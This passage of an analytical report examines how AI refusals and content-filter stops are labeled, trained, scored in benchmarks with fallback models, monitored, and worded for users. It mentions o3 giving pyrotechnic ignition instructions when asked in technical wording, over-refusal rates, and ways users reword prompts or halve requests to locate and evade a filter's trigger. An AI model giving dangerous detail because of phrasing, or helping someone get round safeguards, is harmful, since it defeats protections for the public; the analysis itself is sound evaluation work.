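- Humanizing requests treat the model as if it had a personal life.
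- Safety requests could lead to harm.

CoCoNot's evaluation set contains 1,000 requests of these five types and 379 similar ones that the model should answer. Four of the types have little to do with stopping an output because of its content. The fifth covers copyright, privacy, offensive language and dangerous topics, so results for each type would still combine every reason relevant to a filter. Results for each of the 26 subtypes would be more informative.

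### How often people agree on the reason

A breakdown by reason is only as good as its labels. Von Recum and colleagues' four annotators rarely all chose the same category, and agreement varied greatly between categories. For each refusal, the researchers found the most common label and calculated its share of all the labels that annotators gave:

| Most common label | Closest reason for a stop | Average share of labels |
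|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable for work | Policy violation | 78% |
| Illegal activity | No single match | 67% |
| Privacy | Privacy leakage | 49% |
| Hazardous information | Capability hazard | 42% |
| Intellectual property | Recitation | 39% |

Annotators thus agreed least on intellectual property and hazardous information, two of the reasons that most affect what an agent should do next. Some of this disagreement comes from overlap between categories, because copying a protected book is also illegal, and annotators often labeled racist material as hazardous information as well. Both reasons were also rare in the sample, which makes their figures less reliable. The researchers collected no refusals of requests about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, so the study can't show how well people would recognize such a refusal.

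Automatic classifiers did no better. The best one chose the annotators' most common label in 52.5% of cases, and the best language model, Mistral Large, did so in 52.1%. Random guessing among the 16 categories would succeed 6% of the time. The classifier cost about half a cent per 1,000 refusals, compared with about $10 for GPT-4o. Researchers could therefore afford to label millions of refusals, but nearly half of the labels would differ from the majority's. The models date from 2024, and current ones may do better, but a more capable model doesn't always help. OpenAI's o1 often refused to classify the refusals.

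Even a much better classifier would miscount rare reasons. Suppose a sample has 900 policy refusals and 100 copyright refusals, and a classifier labels 90% of each correctly and mistakes the rest for the other kind. It will label 180 refusals as copyright, but 90 of those are policy refusals. The measured copyright rate would be 18%, almost twice the true rate of 10%.

RefusalBench reports much higher agreement among its judges, with an average of 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but they were agreeing on how fully a model complied, not on why it refused. When a filter stops an output, the provider's own code is a better source for the reason than a judge's guess, if the code is specific. For written refusals, evaluators can reduce the problem by choosing prompts with only one plausible reason to refuse and using that reason as the label.

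### Training a model to refuse by category

Developers who can distinguish reasons for refusing may want to adjust them separately. In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) trained a model to begin every response with a special token that marks it as an answer or a refusal. The model learns to write the kind of response that the token indicates.

The refusal token also lets the developer adjust how readily the model refuses, without retraining it. Before writing a response, the model assigns the token a probability, and it refuses if that probability is above a threshold the developer has chosen. If the probability is 0.4, the model refuses at a threshold of 0.3 and answers at a threshold of 0.5.

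Jain and colleagues then gave each of CoCoNot's five types its own refusal token. The model refuses if the most probable of these tokens is for a type the developer has selected and its probability exceeds the threshold. The researchers could reduce refusals of one type by suppressing its token. Because only one token covers safety, a developer who lowered safety refusals for security work would also lower them for hate speech. Separate tokens for the four reasons would avoid this, but they would need training examples with reliable labels, which are hard to get when annotators disagree so often.

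The method produced fewer mistaken refusals, at the same rate of correct ones, when the training data included acceptable requests that resembled the ones to refuse. This supports adding harmless license requests to training as well as to tests.

Lowering a refusal rate can also make answers worse. Jain and colleagues give the example of a user who asks when George Orwell wrote *The Invisible Man*. With a low threshold for refusing, the model "refuses" by explaining that H. G. Wells wrote it. With a high threshold, it answers that Orwell wrote it in 1952. The refusal is much more useful, but a benchmark that rewards direct answers would score the false answer higher.

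### Judging the answer instead of the request

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI moved away from a simple choice between answering and refusing by training GPT-5 to be as helpful as its safety rules allow. The method addresses a weakness in OpenAI's earlier model o3, which learned to judge the user's intent and could respond differently to the same request depending on its wording. When one prompt asked in technical language for the battery, wiring and current needed to ignite a pyrotechnic material from a distance, o3 gave full instructions, but it refused when another prompt asked for the same information more bluntly.

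Training has two stages. In the first, the model learns from examples to choose between a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that explains itself and suggests alternatives. In the second, it writes responses and receives a reward for each one. One scoring model rates the response's safety, s, from 0 to 1, and another rates its helpfulness, h, on the same scale. The reward is their product:

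r = h × s

Suppose a user asks for something dangerous, and the reward for each answer is its helpfulness score multiplied by its safety score. With invented scores, a complete answer might get 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might get 0.1 and 1, for a reward of 0.1. A general explanation with safe alternatives might get 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6, so the model learns to prefer it. But a fuller answer with a minor violation might get 1 and 0.8, and its reward of 0.8 would beat the safe explanation. The method therefore relies on the safety score falling steeply enough when an answer goes too far.

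Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT. The prompts covered illegal activity, sexual content, hate speech and private data, but there was no separate category for copyright. The researchers compared two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training. The new training made responses to dual-use prompts safer. On malicious prompts, safety stayed about the same overall, with a slight decline for illegal activity. Safe responses to malicious prompts became more helpful, by more than one point on a four-point scale.

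GPT-5 was also safer than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. The two models differ in many other ways, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the training. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, GPT-5's unsafe answers were also less serious. A reasoning model OpenAI used as a grader rated 14.7% of them moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

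Human reviewers, who didn't see OpenAI's rules, mostly agreed. Comparing the two smaller models, they rated 90% of the new model's responses safe and 87% of the old one's. They found the new model more helpful in 53% of cases and the old one in 30%, with ties in the rest. OpenAI was evaluating its own method, but the controlled comparison and the reviewers' independence make the results fairly persuasive.

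### Why partial answers don't fit a yes-or-no measure

When GPT-5 received the technical question about ignition, it declined to give figures, then offered a checklist of questions for the supplier and a circuit template without numbers. Benchmarks would score this reply differently:

- A list of phrases would find "I can't help" and count a refusal.
- XSTest would count a full refusal if the reply offered only alternatives to what the user asked for.
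- OR-Bench's judge would probably call it an indirect refusal, which also counts as a refusal.
- OpenAI's scale for helpfulness would allow 3 out of 4, because concrete alternatives can advance the user's goal.
- The five-level scale in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) would probably give it a 2, for a partial refusal with a useful alternative, where 5 is the most severe.

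These differences can change how leading models compare. On RefusalBench's dual-use prompts, Grok 4.20 refused 81.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 17.0%. Counting partial answers as refusals raises the rates to 83.8% and 81.3%. This makes the two models look almost equally cautious, although Gemini gave at least partial help with about 80% of the prompts and Grok with about 18%.

RefusalBench isn't entirely consistent about what its main refusal rate counts. Its methods section defines the rate as direct refusals plus replies with no usable content, but its results section uses direct plus indirect refusals. For GPT-5.4 Mini on dual-use prompts, the first definition gives 31.0% and the second 42.1%.

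Partial answers also cause most of the errors that some automatic judges make. When Jain and colleagues checked 150 of their judge's decisions on CoCoNot, they found 13 mistakes. In 12 of them, the model had given a qualified answer that counted as a refusal under the rules, but the judge had labeled it an answer.

A partial answer may be incomplete for reasons other than safety, such as missing information. Nine models in RefusalBench gave 540 partial answers to dual-use prompts, and only about a third cited a safety concern. An evaluator has to check what the answer left out and whether the user needed it. For the ignition question, a licensed technician might need the exact current, while a student might learn enough from the circuit template. If benchmarks reported the shares of full answers, partial answers and refusals separately for each reason, readers could decide which of these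 replies to count.

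## What a single refusal rate hides in scoring and monitoring

Benchmark designers choose their prompts, but a company running an AI product has to count stops among whatever requests its customers send. The simplest figure to track is the pooled refusal rate, which is all stops divided by all requests. This rate can rise even when the filters have become less likely to stop each kind of request, if customers start sending more of the kinds that are stopped most often.

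### How the total can rise while every rate falls

Take an invented company that receives 10,000 requests a month, some general and some about security:

| | General requests | Stops | Security requests | Stops | Pooled rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month one | 9,000 | 90 (1%) | 1,000 | 200 (20%) | 2.9% |
| Month two | 7,000 | 56 (0.8%) | 3,000 | 450 (15%) | 5.06% |

The filters improved for both kinds of request, but the pooled rate rose by almost 75% because security requests, which the filters stop far more often, had grown from 10% to 30% of the traffic. This is an example of Simpson's paradox. A manager who saw only the pooled rate might undo the improvement.

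The company can separate the two effects by applying one month's rates to the other month's requests. Month two's rates would have produced 222 stops (2.22%) on month one's requests, and month one's rates would have produced 670 (6.7%) on month two's requests. So the filters improved, but the change in traffic more than cancelled the gain.

The pooled rate can also fall because refusals drive users away. Suppose many security customers, who are refused most often, get tired of refusals and leave, so that month three has 9,500 general requests and 500 security requests, with the same filters as month two. The pooled rate drops to 1.51%, the lowest so far.

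Real averages conceal differences just as large, as the refusals that Campbell and colleagues counted among student cyber defenders showed.

The total is still useful for planning capacity. Anthropic tells developers to set the fallback model's rate limits for the volume of refusals they expect, and the invented company would start from its 506 stops. It would also need the reasons for those stops, because Anthropic sends different categories of refusal to different models.

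### Three measures for each reason

A refusal rate combines good stops with bad ones and leaves out the requests that the filters should have stopped. Three measures, calculated separately for each reason, would cover what it misses:

| Measure | Calculation | Labels it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful stops | Acceptable requests stopped for this reason, divided by all acceptable requests of the relevant kind | Whether each request was acceptable, and the reason for each stop |
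| Misses | Unacceptable requests of this kind that got the forbidden content, divided by all unacceptable requests of this kind | Whether each request was unacceptable and why, and what the answer contained |
| Recoveries | Wrongly stopped tasks that were later completed properly, divided by all wrongly stopped tasks | An identifier linking the attempts, and whether the result and the method were right |

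Suppose that 100 of the 3,000 security requests in month two were unacceptable and the filters stopped 90 of them, a miss rate of 10%. The other 360 stops were mistakes, so the wrongful-stop rate was 360 out of 2,900 acceptable requests, or 12.4%. If users later completed 270 of the 360 wrongly stopped tasks, the recovery rate was 75%, and 90 acceptable tasks were never finished. The refusal rate would be 15% whether users completed all 360 tasks or none.

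Reviewers need different information to label each kind of stop. For a recitation stop, they need to know whether the user is allowed to copy the text. For a privacy stop, they need to know whose data it is and who would have received it. Policy violations depend on the rules the developer chose, and capability hazards often depend on who was asking, which may not be in the log.

A recitation stop can also be justified by the output when the request was fine, as when a user asks for a summary and the model starts copying the article. To check this, the reviewer needs the blocked text, which Gemini deletes. The user should still get a summary, so the company should track whether the task was completed after the stop.

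The recovery rate should count only tasks that were completed properly, because a log can end in success after a bad repair. If an agent rewords a license until it passes the filter, the task isn't complete. If an unauthorized user disguises an exploit request until it gets through, that isn't a recovery either, and it should be counted as a miss.

Misses are the hardest to measure, because a log of stops contains none of them. In the example, ten of the 2,550 answered requests are misses. If reviewers read 300 of those requests at random, they have a 29% chance of finding no misses. A company can estimate misses with less effort by sending test prompts known to be unacceptable, although real attackers may write different ones.

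### Three scores from the same test

Stops also affect tests of what a model can do. Suppose a model attempts 200 tasks, solves 150 and fails 30, while its safeguards stop the other 20. Evaluators could report any of three scores:

| Treatment of stops | Calculation | Score | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 150 of 200 | 75% | What users get from this model alone, with its safeguards on |
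| Exclude them | 150 of 180 | 83.3% | How well the model does on tasks the safeguards let through |
| Use a fallback model, which solves 12 | 162 of 200 | 81% | What users get from the two models together |

Without safeguards, the underlying model would solve between 150 and 170 of the 200 tasks, or 75% to 85%, depending on how it did on the 20 stopped tasks. None of the scores above measures this, and the 83.3% would be a good estimate only if the stopped tasks were about as hard as the rest.

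Excluding stopped tasks also means that models are scored on different tasks. In the extreme case, a model would score 100% if its safeguards happened to stop every task it would have failed. Evaluators can avoid this by comparing models only on tasks where none of them was stopped, but those tasks may include little security or biology.

### How evaluators scored Claude Fable 5

Evaluators had to choose among these methods when Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026. Fable 5 refused so often on biology and cybersecurity that Vals AI used Opus 4.8 as a fallback (*Claude Fable 5*, 2026). *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI also published scores that counted every refusal as a failure. With refusals counted this way, the overall Vals Index barely changed, from 75.14% to 74.92%, but Fable 5 fell from second place to 94th on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.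 Opus 4.8 had supplied about 40% of the correct answers credited to Fable 5.

Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives the number of tasks in which a fallback model took part, which is enough to calculate the third score for two benchmarks:

| Benchmark and model | Fallback answers count | Fallback tasks count as failures | Fallback tasks excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, Fable 5 | 93.2% | 55.6% | Not available |
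| Terminal-Bench 2.1, Fable 5.1 | 85.0% | 79.0% | 86.5% |
| SRE Bench, Fable 5.1 | 22.9% | 10.7% | 41.8% |

How fallbacks are scored makes a modest difference on Terminal-Bench, which tests work in a command-line terminal, because only 23 of 267 tasks fell back. On SRE Bench, 195 of 262 tasks fell back, and the highest score is almost four times the lowest, depending on the scoring method. The 41.8% score covers only the 67 tasks that did not fall back, which may be unusually easy. The 22.9% score is more relevant to a developer planning to use Fable 5.1 with fallback for similar work.

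*Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the pass rate was 22.8% when Fable 5 completed the task alone, 17.6% when Opus 4.8 took over, and 22.0% overall. These rates imply that Opus 4.8 took over in about 15% of tasks, but the article puts refusals at about 35%, so the numbers probably don't all describe the same set of tasks.

Artificial Analysis (2026), another independent tester, published only blended scores, but disclosed that about 8% of tasks in its Intelligence Index fell back. Anthropic's figure was fewer than 5% of sessions. Both can be right, because exam questions contain more biology than ordinary traffic and a task isn't the same unit as a session. By November, the leaderboard entry in Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* had the label "Max, Default Fallback". The label is an improvement, but readers also need the share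 of tasks that fell back to judge how much of the score came from Fable.

### What Inspect does with a refusal

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) publishes Inspect, an open-source framework for running such tests. According to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, Inspect records a classifier refusal with the stop reason "content_filter" and keeps Anthropic's category in a separate field. By default, it handles the refusal like any other output. If the agent doesn't retry, the agent stops working and Inspect scores the task, typically as zero, which the documentation calls "indistinguishable from a genuine failure of the task". An evaluator who keeps the default settings will therefore usually count stops as failures, perhaps without knowing that any occurred.

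Inspect's `fail_on_refusal` setting instead turns a refusal into an error that identifies the model and the refusal category. By itself, the setting ends the whole test at the first refusal, so evaluators also have to configure Inspect to continue after errors. If they apply the setting to the whole test, it also covers the model that grades the answers, unless they exempt that model. It is useful to separate the grader's refusals from the tested model's, because a grader's refusal doesn't show whether the tested model solved the task.

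Retries can make two agents look different when only their settings differ. Inspect's built-in react agent doesn't retry a refused step by default, while its deepagent retries up to three times. Suppose a filter stops 2% of calls at random and a task takes 20 calls. The react agent would get through the task without a stop 67% of the time, and deepagent would almost always finish. If the content determines the stops, as seemed true of most refusals in Jordan's tests, retries make no difference. Evaluators comparing agents should give them the same number of retries and report how many they used.

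When a fallback model answers, Inspect records both models and counts the fallbacks in each task, so one run is enough to calculate all three scores. According to UK AISI's page, the API doesn't report why the first model refused in these cases, but Anthropic now includes the refusal category in the marker for the switch. An evaluator who wants to group fallbacks by reason should check whether the category appears in Inspect's log.

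### Tests with the safeguards off

Testing a model for dangerous abilities with its safeguards on can be badly misleading. If a classifier stops nine out of ten exploit tasks, a low score shows that the classifier works on those prompts, but not what an attacker could do with the model after getting past it. Developers therefore also test models with their safeguards off.

Testing a model with and without safeguards can support different conclusions about it. Anthropic found Opus 4.8 somewhat more capable than Opus 4.7 on most of its cybersecurity tests without safeguards, but the two performed comparably with them. The result without safeguards matters for deciding how strong the safeguards need to be, and the result with them matters for understanding what an ordinary customer can do. *It was in the system card*, by onyxdigital, reports that the system card for the later Opus 5 disclosed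 for each of four cybersecurity benchmarks that the safeguards were off.

Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same model, reports scores with and without the extra safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% without them. Fable 5 scored 84.3% with them, and 20.9% of its trials fell back to Opus 4.8 for the rest of the task. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, the scores were nearly identical, at 80.3% and 80%. Anthropic gave no separate Fable score for ProgramBench, in which a model rebuilds a program from its compiled form, because the cyber classifiers block that kind of work and the score would have mostly or entirely reflected Opus's performance.

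Outside evaluators usually can't turn the safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organizations doing beneficial cybersecurity or biomedical work can apply for Mythos, so some may be able to compare the two versions. Results with safeguards on also need a date, because safeguards can change. The 55.6% score on GPQA, for example, came before Anthropic retrained its biology classifier in August.

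### Refusals that error dashboards miss

In everyday use, nobody grades each answer, so a company depends on monitoring to notice when an output is stopped. An error dashboard won't show Claude's classifier refusals because they arrive as successful responses.

Caura.ai, which runs PeerRank, a benchmark where models grade one another, described such a failure in *Fable 5 out-fights every rival on the board* (2026). Its software reported that all 110 calls to Fable 5 had succeeded, but four had returned no text. When the company sent those four questions again, the stop reason was "refusal". All four were about basic biology, such as the difference between DNA and RNA.

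The next run had 200 questions. The software detected six blank answers from Fable 5 but still counted their grades, around 1 out of 10, in the model's average. Fable 5 came third with 8.35, and the leader scored 8.48. Without the six blanks, Fable 5 would have averaged about 8.58. Whether it deserved first place depends on whether the ranking is meant to measure answer quality or usefulness to someone without a fallback.

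Turning on fallback gives users an answer but makes the first refusal even harder to see, because the final response contains the second model's text and ends normally. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that in Claude Code, evaluators had to search a separate log to find out which model had done the work.

Anthropic advises developers to record one event for each refusal and one for each response that a fallback model serves, then set an alert on the gap between the two counts. If there are 500 refusals on Monday and a fallback model answers 480 of them, the gap is 20. If it answers only 300 of 500 on Tuesday, the gap is 200, though an error dashboard could look normal on both days. An engineer should then check whether the fallback model has reached its rate limit or a new part of the application lacks fallback.

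The counts are easy to get wrong, because the final stop reason records only refusals that no fallback resolved. A developer has to combine it with the usage record, which lists every model that ran:

| What happened | Final stop reason | Models in the usage record | Add to refusals | Add to fallback answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable answers | Normal | Fable | 0 | 0 |
| Fable refuses, with no fallback | "refusal" | Fable | 1 | 0 |
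| Fable refuses and Opus answers | Normal | Fable and Opus | 1 | 1 |
| Fable and Opus both refuse | "refusal" | Fable and Opus | 1 | 0 |
| A later turn goes straight to Opus, which answers | Normal | Opus | 0 | 0 |

The last row needs a separate count. After one refusal, Anthropic may send the next nine turns directly to Opus. If the developer counted those as fallback answers, one refusal would have ten answers, and the nine extra could hide nine other users who were refused and got no answer.

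The gap can also stay the same while refusals rise. If refusals rose from 500 to 5,000 and Opus answered 4,980, the gap would still be 20, although ten times as many users were getting a weaker model. So the company should also chart refusals by category. The categories matter because reasoning_extraction refusals have no recommended fallback and will normally stay in the gap. An engineer who saw only the total might look for a capacity problem.

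Anthropic doesn't offer automatic fallback for batches, so every refused item stays unanswered until the developer resubmits it. Anthropic also warns that a refused turn in its Managed Agents service can have the ordinary stop reason "end_turn", so developers have to check a second field for the refusal.

A simpler option is to turn refusals into errors, so that existing alerts detect them. Pydantic's *Raise Content Filter Error* describes a setting that does this for all responses with the finish reason "content_filter", including responses that contain some text. Developers should make sure their software doesn't automatically retry the request, as it might after a network error.

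### When the samples get too small

The best argument against splitting stops by reason is that many groups will contain only a handful of cases. In Vals AI's Terminal-Bench run, 23 of 267 tasks fell back, or 8.6%. If the tasks were independent, underlying rates from 5.8% to 12.6% would be reasonably consistent with that result (the 95% confidence interval). The real uncertainty is probably greater. Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 different tasks, exactly a third of 267, so Vals AI probably ran each one three times, and a task that triggers the classifier once is likely to trigger it again.

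Dividing the 23 fallbacks further would leave very little to compare. Suppose 20 were for cybersecurity and three for biology. If the test produced three biology stops on average, about 20% of runs would have one or none by chance, so a reported fall of two thirds could be noise.

A refusal rate of zero can also be misleading. Endor Labs saw no safety refusals when it tested Fable 5 on 200 security-related coding tasks. If the underlying rate were 1%, a test of that size would still show no refusals 13% of the time. But chance can't explain the contrast with SRE Bench, where three quarters of the tasks fell back with Fable 5.1. The two tests used different versions of the model and very different work, so neither rate reliably predicts what another company's agent would encounter.

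Separate alerts also produce more false alarms. If a company has one alert for each of the four reasons, and each has a 5% chance of going off by accident in a given week, at least one will go off by accident in about 19% of weeks, and engineers may start to ignore the alerts.

These are good grounds for not publishing a monthly percentage for every stop reason or waking an engineer over two extra copyright stops, but not for discarding the reasons. The invented company had 200 security stops in month one and 450 in month two, enough to show that the rate had fallen. For a rare reason, it can report the count, combine several months and have someone read each case. Three privacy stops are too few for a useful rate, but reading them may show that all three came from the same broken form.

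## How the wording of a refusal affects users

Users have only the message on the screen to tell them why an output was stopped, while the company can check its logs. In experiments, people consistently dislike bare refusals most, and an explanation helps somewhat. The experiments are much less useful for deciding whether a refusal over copyright needs a different message from one over privacy, because researchers have mostly varied the wording of the refusal and not the reason for it.

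### Experiments on wording

*As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024) compared four styles of denial with about 105 participants. People found a brief denial without a reason the most frustrating and the least useful, and generally liked denials that steered them toward something else. One of the two experiments concerned technical limits and the other policy restrictions, so the study mainly compared styles rather than reasons.

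Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, ran a larger experiment. Each of 480 participants received eight questions, such as how vaccines work, along with a harmless or malicious motive for asking. They then rated a prepared response on scales from 1 to 7. The average ratings were as follows:

| Response | Helpfulness | Satisfaction | Transparency | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
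| Full answer | 5.38 | 5.52 | 5.35 | 2.30 |
| Partial compliance | 3.96 | 4.11 | 4.41 | 3.41 |
| Refusal with a reason | 2.30 | 2.84 | 4.25 | 4.61 |
| Refusal with an alternative | 2.59 | 2.78 | 3.58 | 4.57 |
| Bare refusal | 1.70 | 2.07 | 2.72 | 5.15 |

Giving a reason raised transparency by about 1.5 points over a bare refusal. Users understood the decision better but still didn't have what they wanted, and their satisfaction rose only half as much.

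Partial compliance did best of the four kinds of refusal. Zheng and colleagues define it as giving vague, general information without mentioning that anything is being held back. Participants still rated it slightly more transparent than a refusal that gave a reason. The serious flaw in partial compliance is that users could easily mistake such an answer for a complete one, which was also the objection to Fable 5's silently weakened answers. A provider that chose its messages by satisfaction scores alone would have an incentive to hide its refusals.

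The ratings probably exaggerate how much people mind refusals in general, because the questions looked harmless and refusing to explain vaccines seems absurd. The participants were also role-playing. Even those with a malicious motive preferred full answers, which is another reason not to treat satisfaction as the only goal.

The experiment included privacy questions, such as how to check someone's academic record. The category of question explained only about 0.5% of the variation in how ethically appropriate people found the responses, while the type of response explained 22%. This suggests that wording matters more than topic, at least when every question looks innocent. Zheng and colleagues left out copyright because they considered such requests "typically unambiguously harmful", but some are harmless, such as a developer asking for help adding the GPL to their own project.

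Participants in that study saw each kind of refusal only once. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of repeated refusals. They showed 599 people 18 questions each, with zero, two or four refusals. Some refusals ended with a short reason, either that the AI had found too little information or that the information conflicted.

When there were two refusals, giving a reason raised participants' satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. With four, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, a difference that could be due to chance. It made no difference which of the two reasons participants saw, but both concerned what the AI knew rather than content rules. Participants were also more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated the false answers less accurate than the true ones.

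If a legal assistant stops on every third lease, polite explanations may do little for its users, who still need a way to finish the task.

### Whether people mind some reasons more than others

Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, did compare reasons, using 49,938 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people see two models' answers to their prompt and choose the better one. A classifier sorted the answers into ethical refusals, technical refusals and several other types:

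| Type of answer | Share of votes won | Share won against an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36% | Not reported |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 4% |
| Answer with an ethical disclaimer | 38% | 27% |

Pasch found that an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by about 37 percentage points, compared with 21 for a technical one, after adjusting for the models involved and for the length and relevance of the answers. People may accept that a model can't look up today's gold price more readily than they accept a refusal on moral grounds.

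However, ethical and technical refusals also differ in how much they explain. Pasch's example of a technical refusal says that the model has no access to real-time data. The example of an ethical refusal, to a question about hacking, says only "I'm sorry, I cannot help with that request." Some of the penalty for ethical refusals may therefore be for giving no reason. Longer ethical refusals won more often, whereas length made no clear difference to technical ones. The study was also observational, so users who received ethical refusals had asked different questions from those who received technical ones.

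The disclaimers in the last row are answers that mention an ethical concern but still attempt the task. When compared with ordinary answers, they did far better than refusals did, although some of them may have withheld nothing. This is encouraging for developers who want the benefits of partial compliance without the concealment, because a model can help where it can and disclose what it left out.

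Pasch groups legal, moral and safety concerns into one ethical category, so the data can't show how people react to copyright or privacy refusals specifically. They do show that people are more forgiving when they can see the point of a refusal. Ethical refusals won 7% of votes when a moderation tool had not flagged the prompt, 11% when it had, and 15% when it had flagged the prompt as illicit. But 70% of the ethical refusals were to prompts the tool had not flagged, including requests for jokes and for ways to cheat in video games.

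The tone may also contribute to the penalty. In *‘I’m sorry Dave, I’m afraid I can’t do that’*, Zappavigna (2025) analyzed the language of chatbot refusals and found that they carry moral judgment despite opening with an apology. This tone is particularly unsuitable for reporting that a filter has matched a software license.

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used chat logs to measure whether a refusal makes users less likely to send another message, which ratings and votes don't show. Because models' answers are partly random, the same model sometimes refuses a prompt and sometimes answers a nearly identical one. Comparing how often users send another message in each case gives an estimate of the refusal's effect. Of the 13 combinations of model and dataset with enough data, seven showed a drop of 3 to 17 percentage points in how often users continued, with the largest drop for the original GPT-4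 from 2023. The other six showed no clear effect.

In one of those six, users seemed more likely to continue after a refusal, though the estimate was very uncertain. Kireyev attributes this to persistent users retrying the refused request. So another message after a refusal can come from a satisfied user, an annoyed one or someone trying to get around the filter. Kireyev also treats all refusals alike, whatever their wording.

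### What explanations do on Reddit

Social media companies have been explaining removals for much longer than AI developers have been explaining refusals. *Who, Why, and How* examined 11.8 million moderation events on Reddit between 2021 and 2025, involving 9.3 million users, to see how people behaved after moderators removed their posts. Fuller explanations were among the approaches that worked in routine cases, but the effect of wording depended on how serious the violation was.

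Users also complied more, and censored themselves less, when a bot acted than when a human moderator or the moderation team's shared account did. This is mildly encouraging for AI products, because nearly all their stops are automatic. But moderators choose when to use a bot and when to write a long explanation, so some of these differences may be due to the kinds of cases involved rather than the messages.

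There are also good reasons to doubt that the result carries over to AI. Reddit users wrote the posts that were removed and can learn to write the next one differently, but when Gemini stops a summary for recitation, Gemini wrote the offending text, and the user may have no rule to learn. Reddit users may also care about their standing in a community, and a private chat has no community. If a Reddit user's next post follows the rules, that is a success, whereas a reworded prompt that gets past an AI filter may be a correction or an evasion.

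### Vague messages and specific ones

Detailed messages can help people adapt harmful requests. If one of a request's 16 parts triggers a filter, a message that names the part lets an attacker change it immediately. Without that detail, the attacker can still find the part in four tests by repeatedly halving the request. Real classifiers judge the meaning of the whole request, so the search would usually take longer. The delay is most useful when the provider counts attempts, as OpenAI does for cybersecurity and biology.

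A vague refusal makes innocent users guess what triggered it, as attackers do, and their attempts look much like an attacker's. This may make it harder for the provider to tell the two apart. A specific message lets users correct a real problem, appeal a mistake, or stop wasting time and go elsewhere.

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied the moderation policies of 14 generative AI tools and people's experiences with them in *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy*. According to a University of Chicago summary, users generally found that the tools blocked obviously malicious content well. But fiction writers and artists ran into filters on harmless work, the explanations were often generic, and appeals could be very slow. One user described being "afraid of triggering arbitrary warnings" and giving up on the tool.

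How to weigh these effects depends on the reason for the stop. Suppose a filter stops 10,000 people a month, ten of whom mean harm. A specific message saves 3,000 of the others 20 minutes each, or 1,000 hours in total, but helps one of the ten succeed. The specific message is clearly worth it if that person gets song lyrics, and clearly not if they get help making a dangerous pathogen.

Even for dangerous capabilities, a provider can partly explain a refusal. Someone who has just asked for an exploit learns almost nothing from being told that the concern is cybersecurity. Knowing which phrase triggered the refusal, or how close the request came to passing, would help an attacker. Innocent users mostly need the general reason and a next step, so a provider can give them both and keep the trigger secret. For copied text, it can also link to the matching source, as Microsoft does for code, which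 helps users check whether they may copy it.

None of the experiments above tested this trade-off. Zheng and colleagues assigned people malicious motives and measured their reactions, but did not test whether a better explanation would have helped them get the forbidden answer.

### Four sample messages

A useful message would cover what happened, what the stop does not imply and what the user can do. For recitation, it might read:

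> A filter stopped this answer because it closely matched existing text. This doesn't mean you did anything wrong or that you can't use the text. You can ask for a summary, or copy the original if you have the right to.

The first sentence doesn't use the word "copyrighted", because the filter detects only that the text matched. The second addresses the suspicions that Claude's "content filtering policy" error raised among developers. The third doesn't suggest trying again, because many recitation stops recur with the same document.

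For the support ticket with two bank account numbers, a privacy message might be:

> A privacy filter stopped this summary because it contained a bank account number. This isn't a judgment about why you asked. You can request the summary without the number, or open the original ticket if you have access.

The message names the type of data but must not repeat the number itself, which some refusals in Lee and Lee's tests did. This kind of message would be unsafe if someone asked whether a neighbor has a psychiatric record and it appeared only when a record existed, because it would reveal that there is one. The system should then give the same reply whether or not a record exists, such as "I can't discuss other people's medical records."

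For a policy violation, the French chatbot that Azure blocked could show this:

> A filter labeled this answer as sexual content, which this app doesn't allow. The filter can be wrong, and the label describes the answer, not you. You can rephrase your request or report a mistake.

If a refusal names the specific reason, a user who had only been choosing between "tu" and "vous" in French would see at once that the filter was wrong. A generic message about violating a policy might leave them wondering what they had said. Advising users to rephrase is reasonable when a policy stops an output, because the policy is usually meant to produce a milder answer.

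Requests involving self-harm need a different message because the user may be in danger and offering support comes first. Li and colleagues found that GPT-4o's bare refusals were 72% identical, and that it sometimes answered emotional requests with the same formula and added sympathy, saying it was sorry the user felt that way but couldn't assist. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a paper on mental health support, argues for treating a refusal as part of the whole conversation. A person who has just described despair needs to know where to get help and that they can keep talking.

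The company that asked for an exploit against its own server could receive this message about a capability hazard:

> An automatic check stopped this request because it could help someone carry out a cyberattack. The check also stops legitimate security work, so this doesn't mean you intend harm. You can ask how to repair the flaw, or apply for verified access if you need to test it.

This message identifies the subject of concern but not what triggered the check, and it doesn't invite the user to reword the request. It should mention verification only if the provider offers it for that model and kind of work. If the account's recent history caused the check, the message should mention that too. OpenAI's newer notice doesn't.

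A program can use these messages only if it receives the reason the output was stopped. If all it gets is "content_filter", it should tell the user that a content filter stopped the answer and that the provider gave no further reason.

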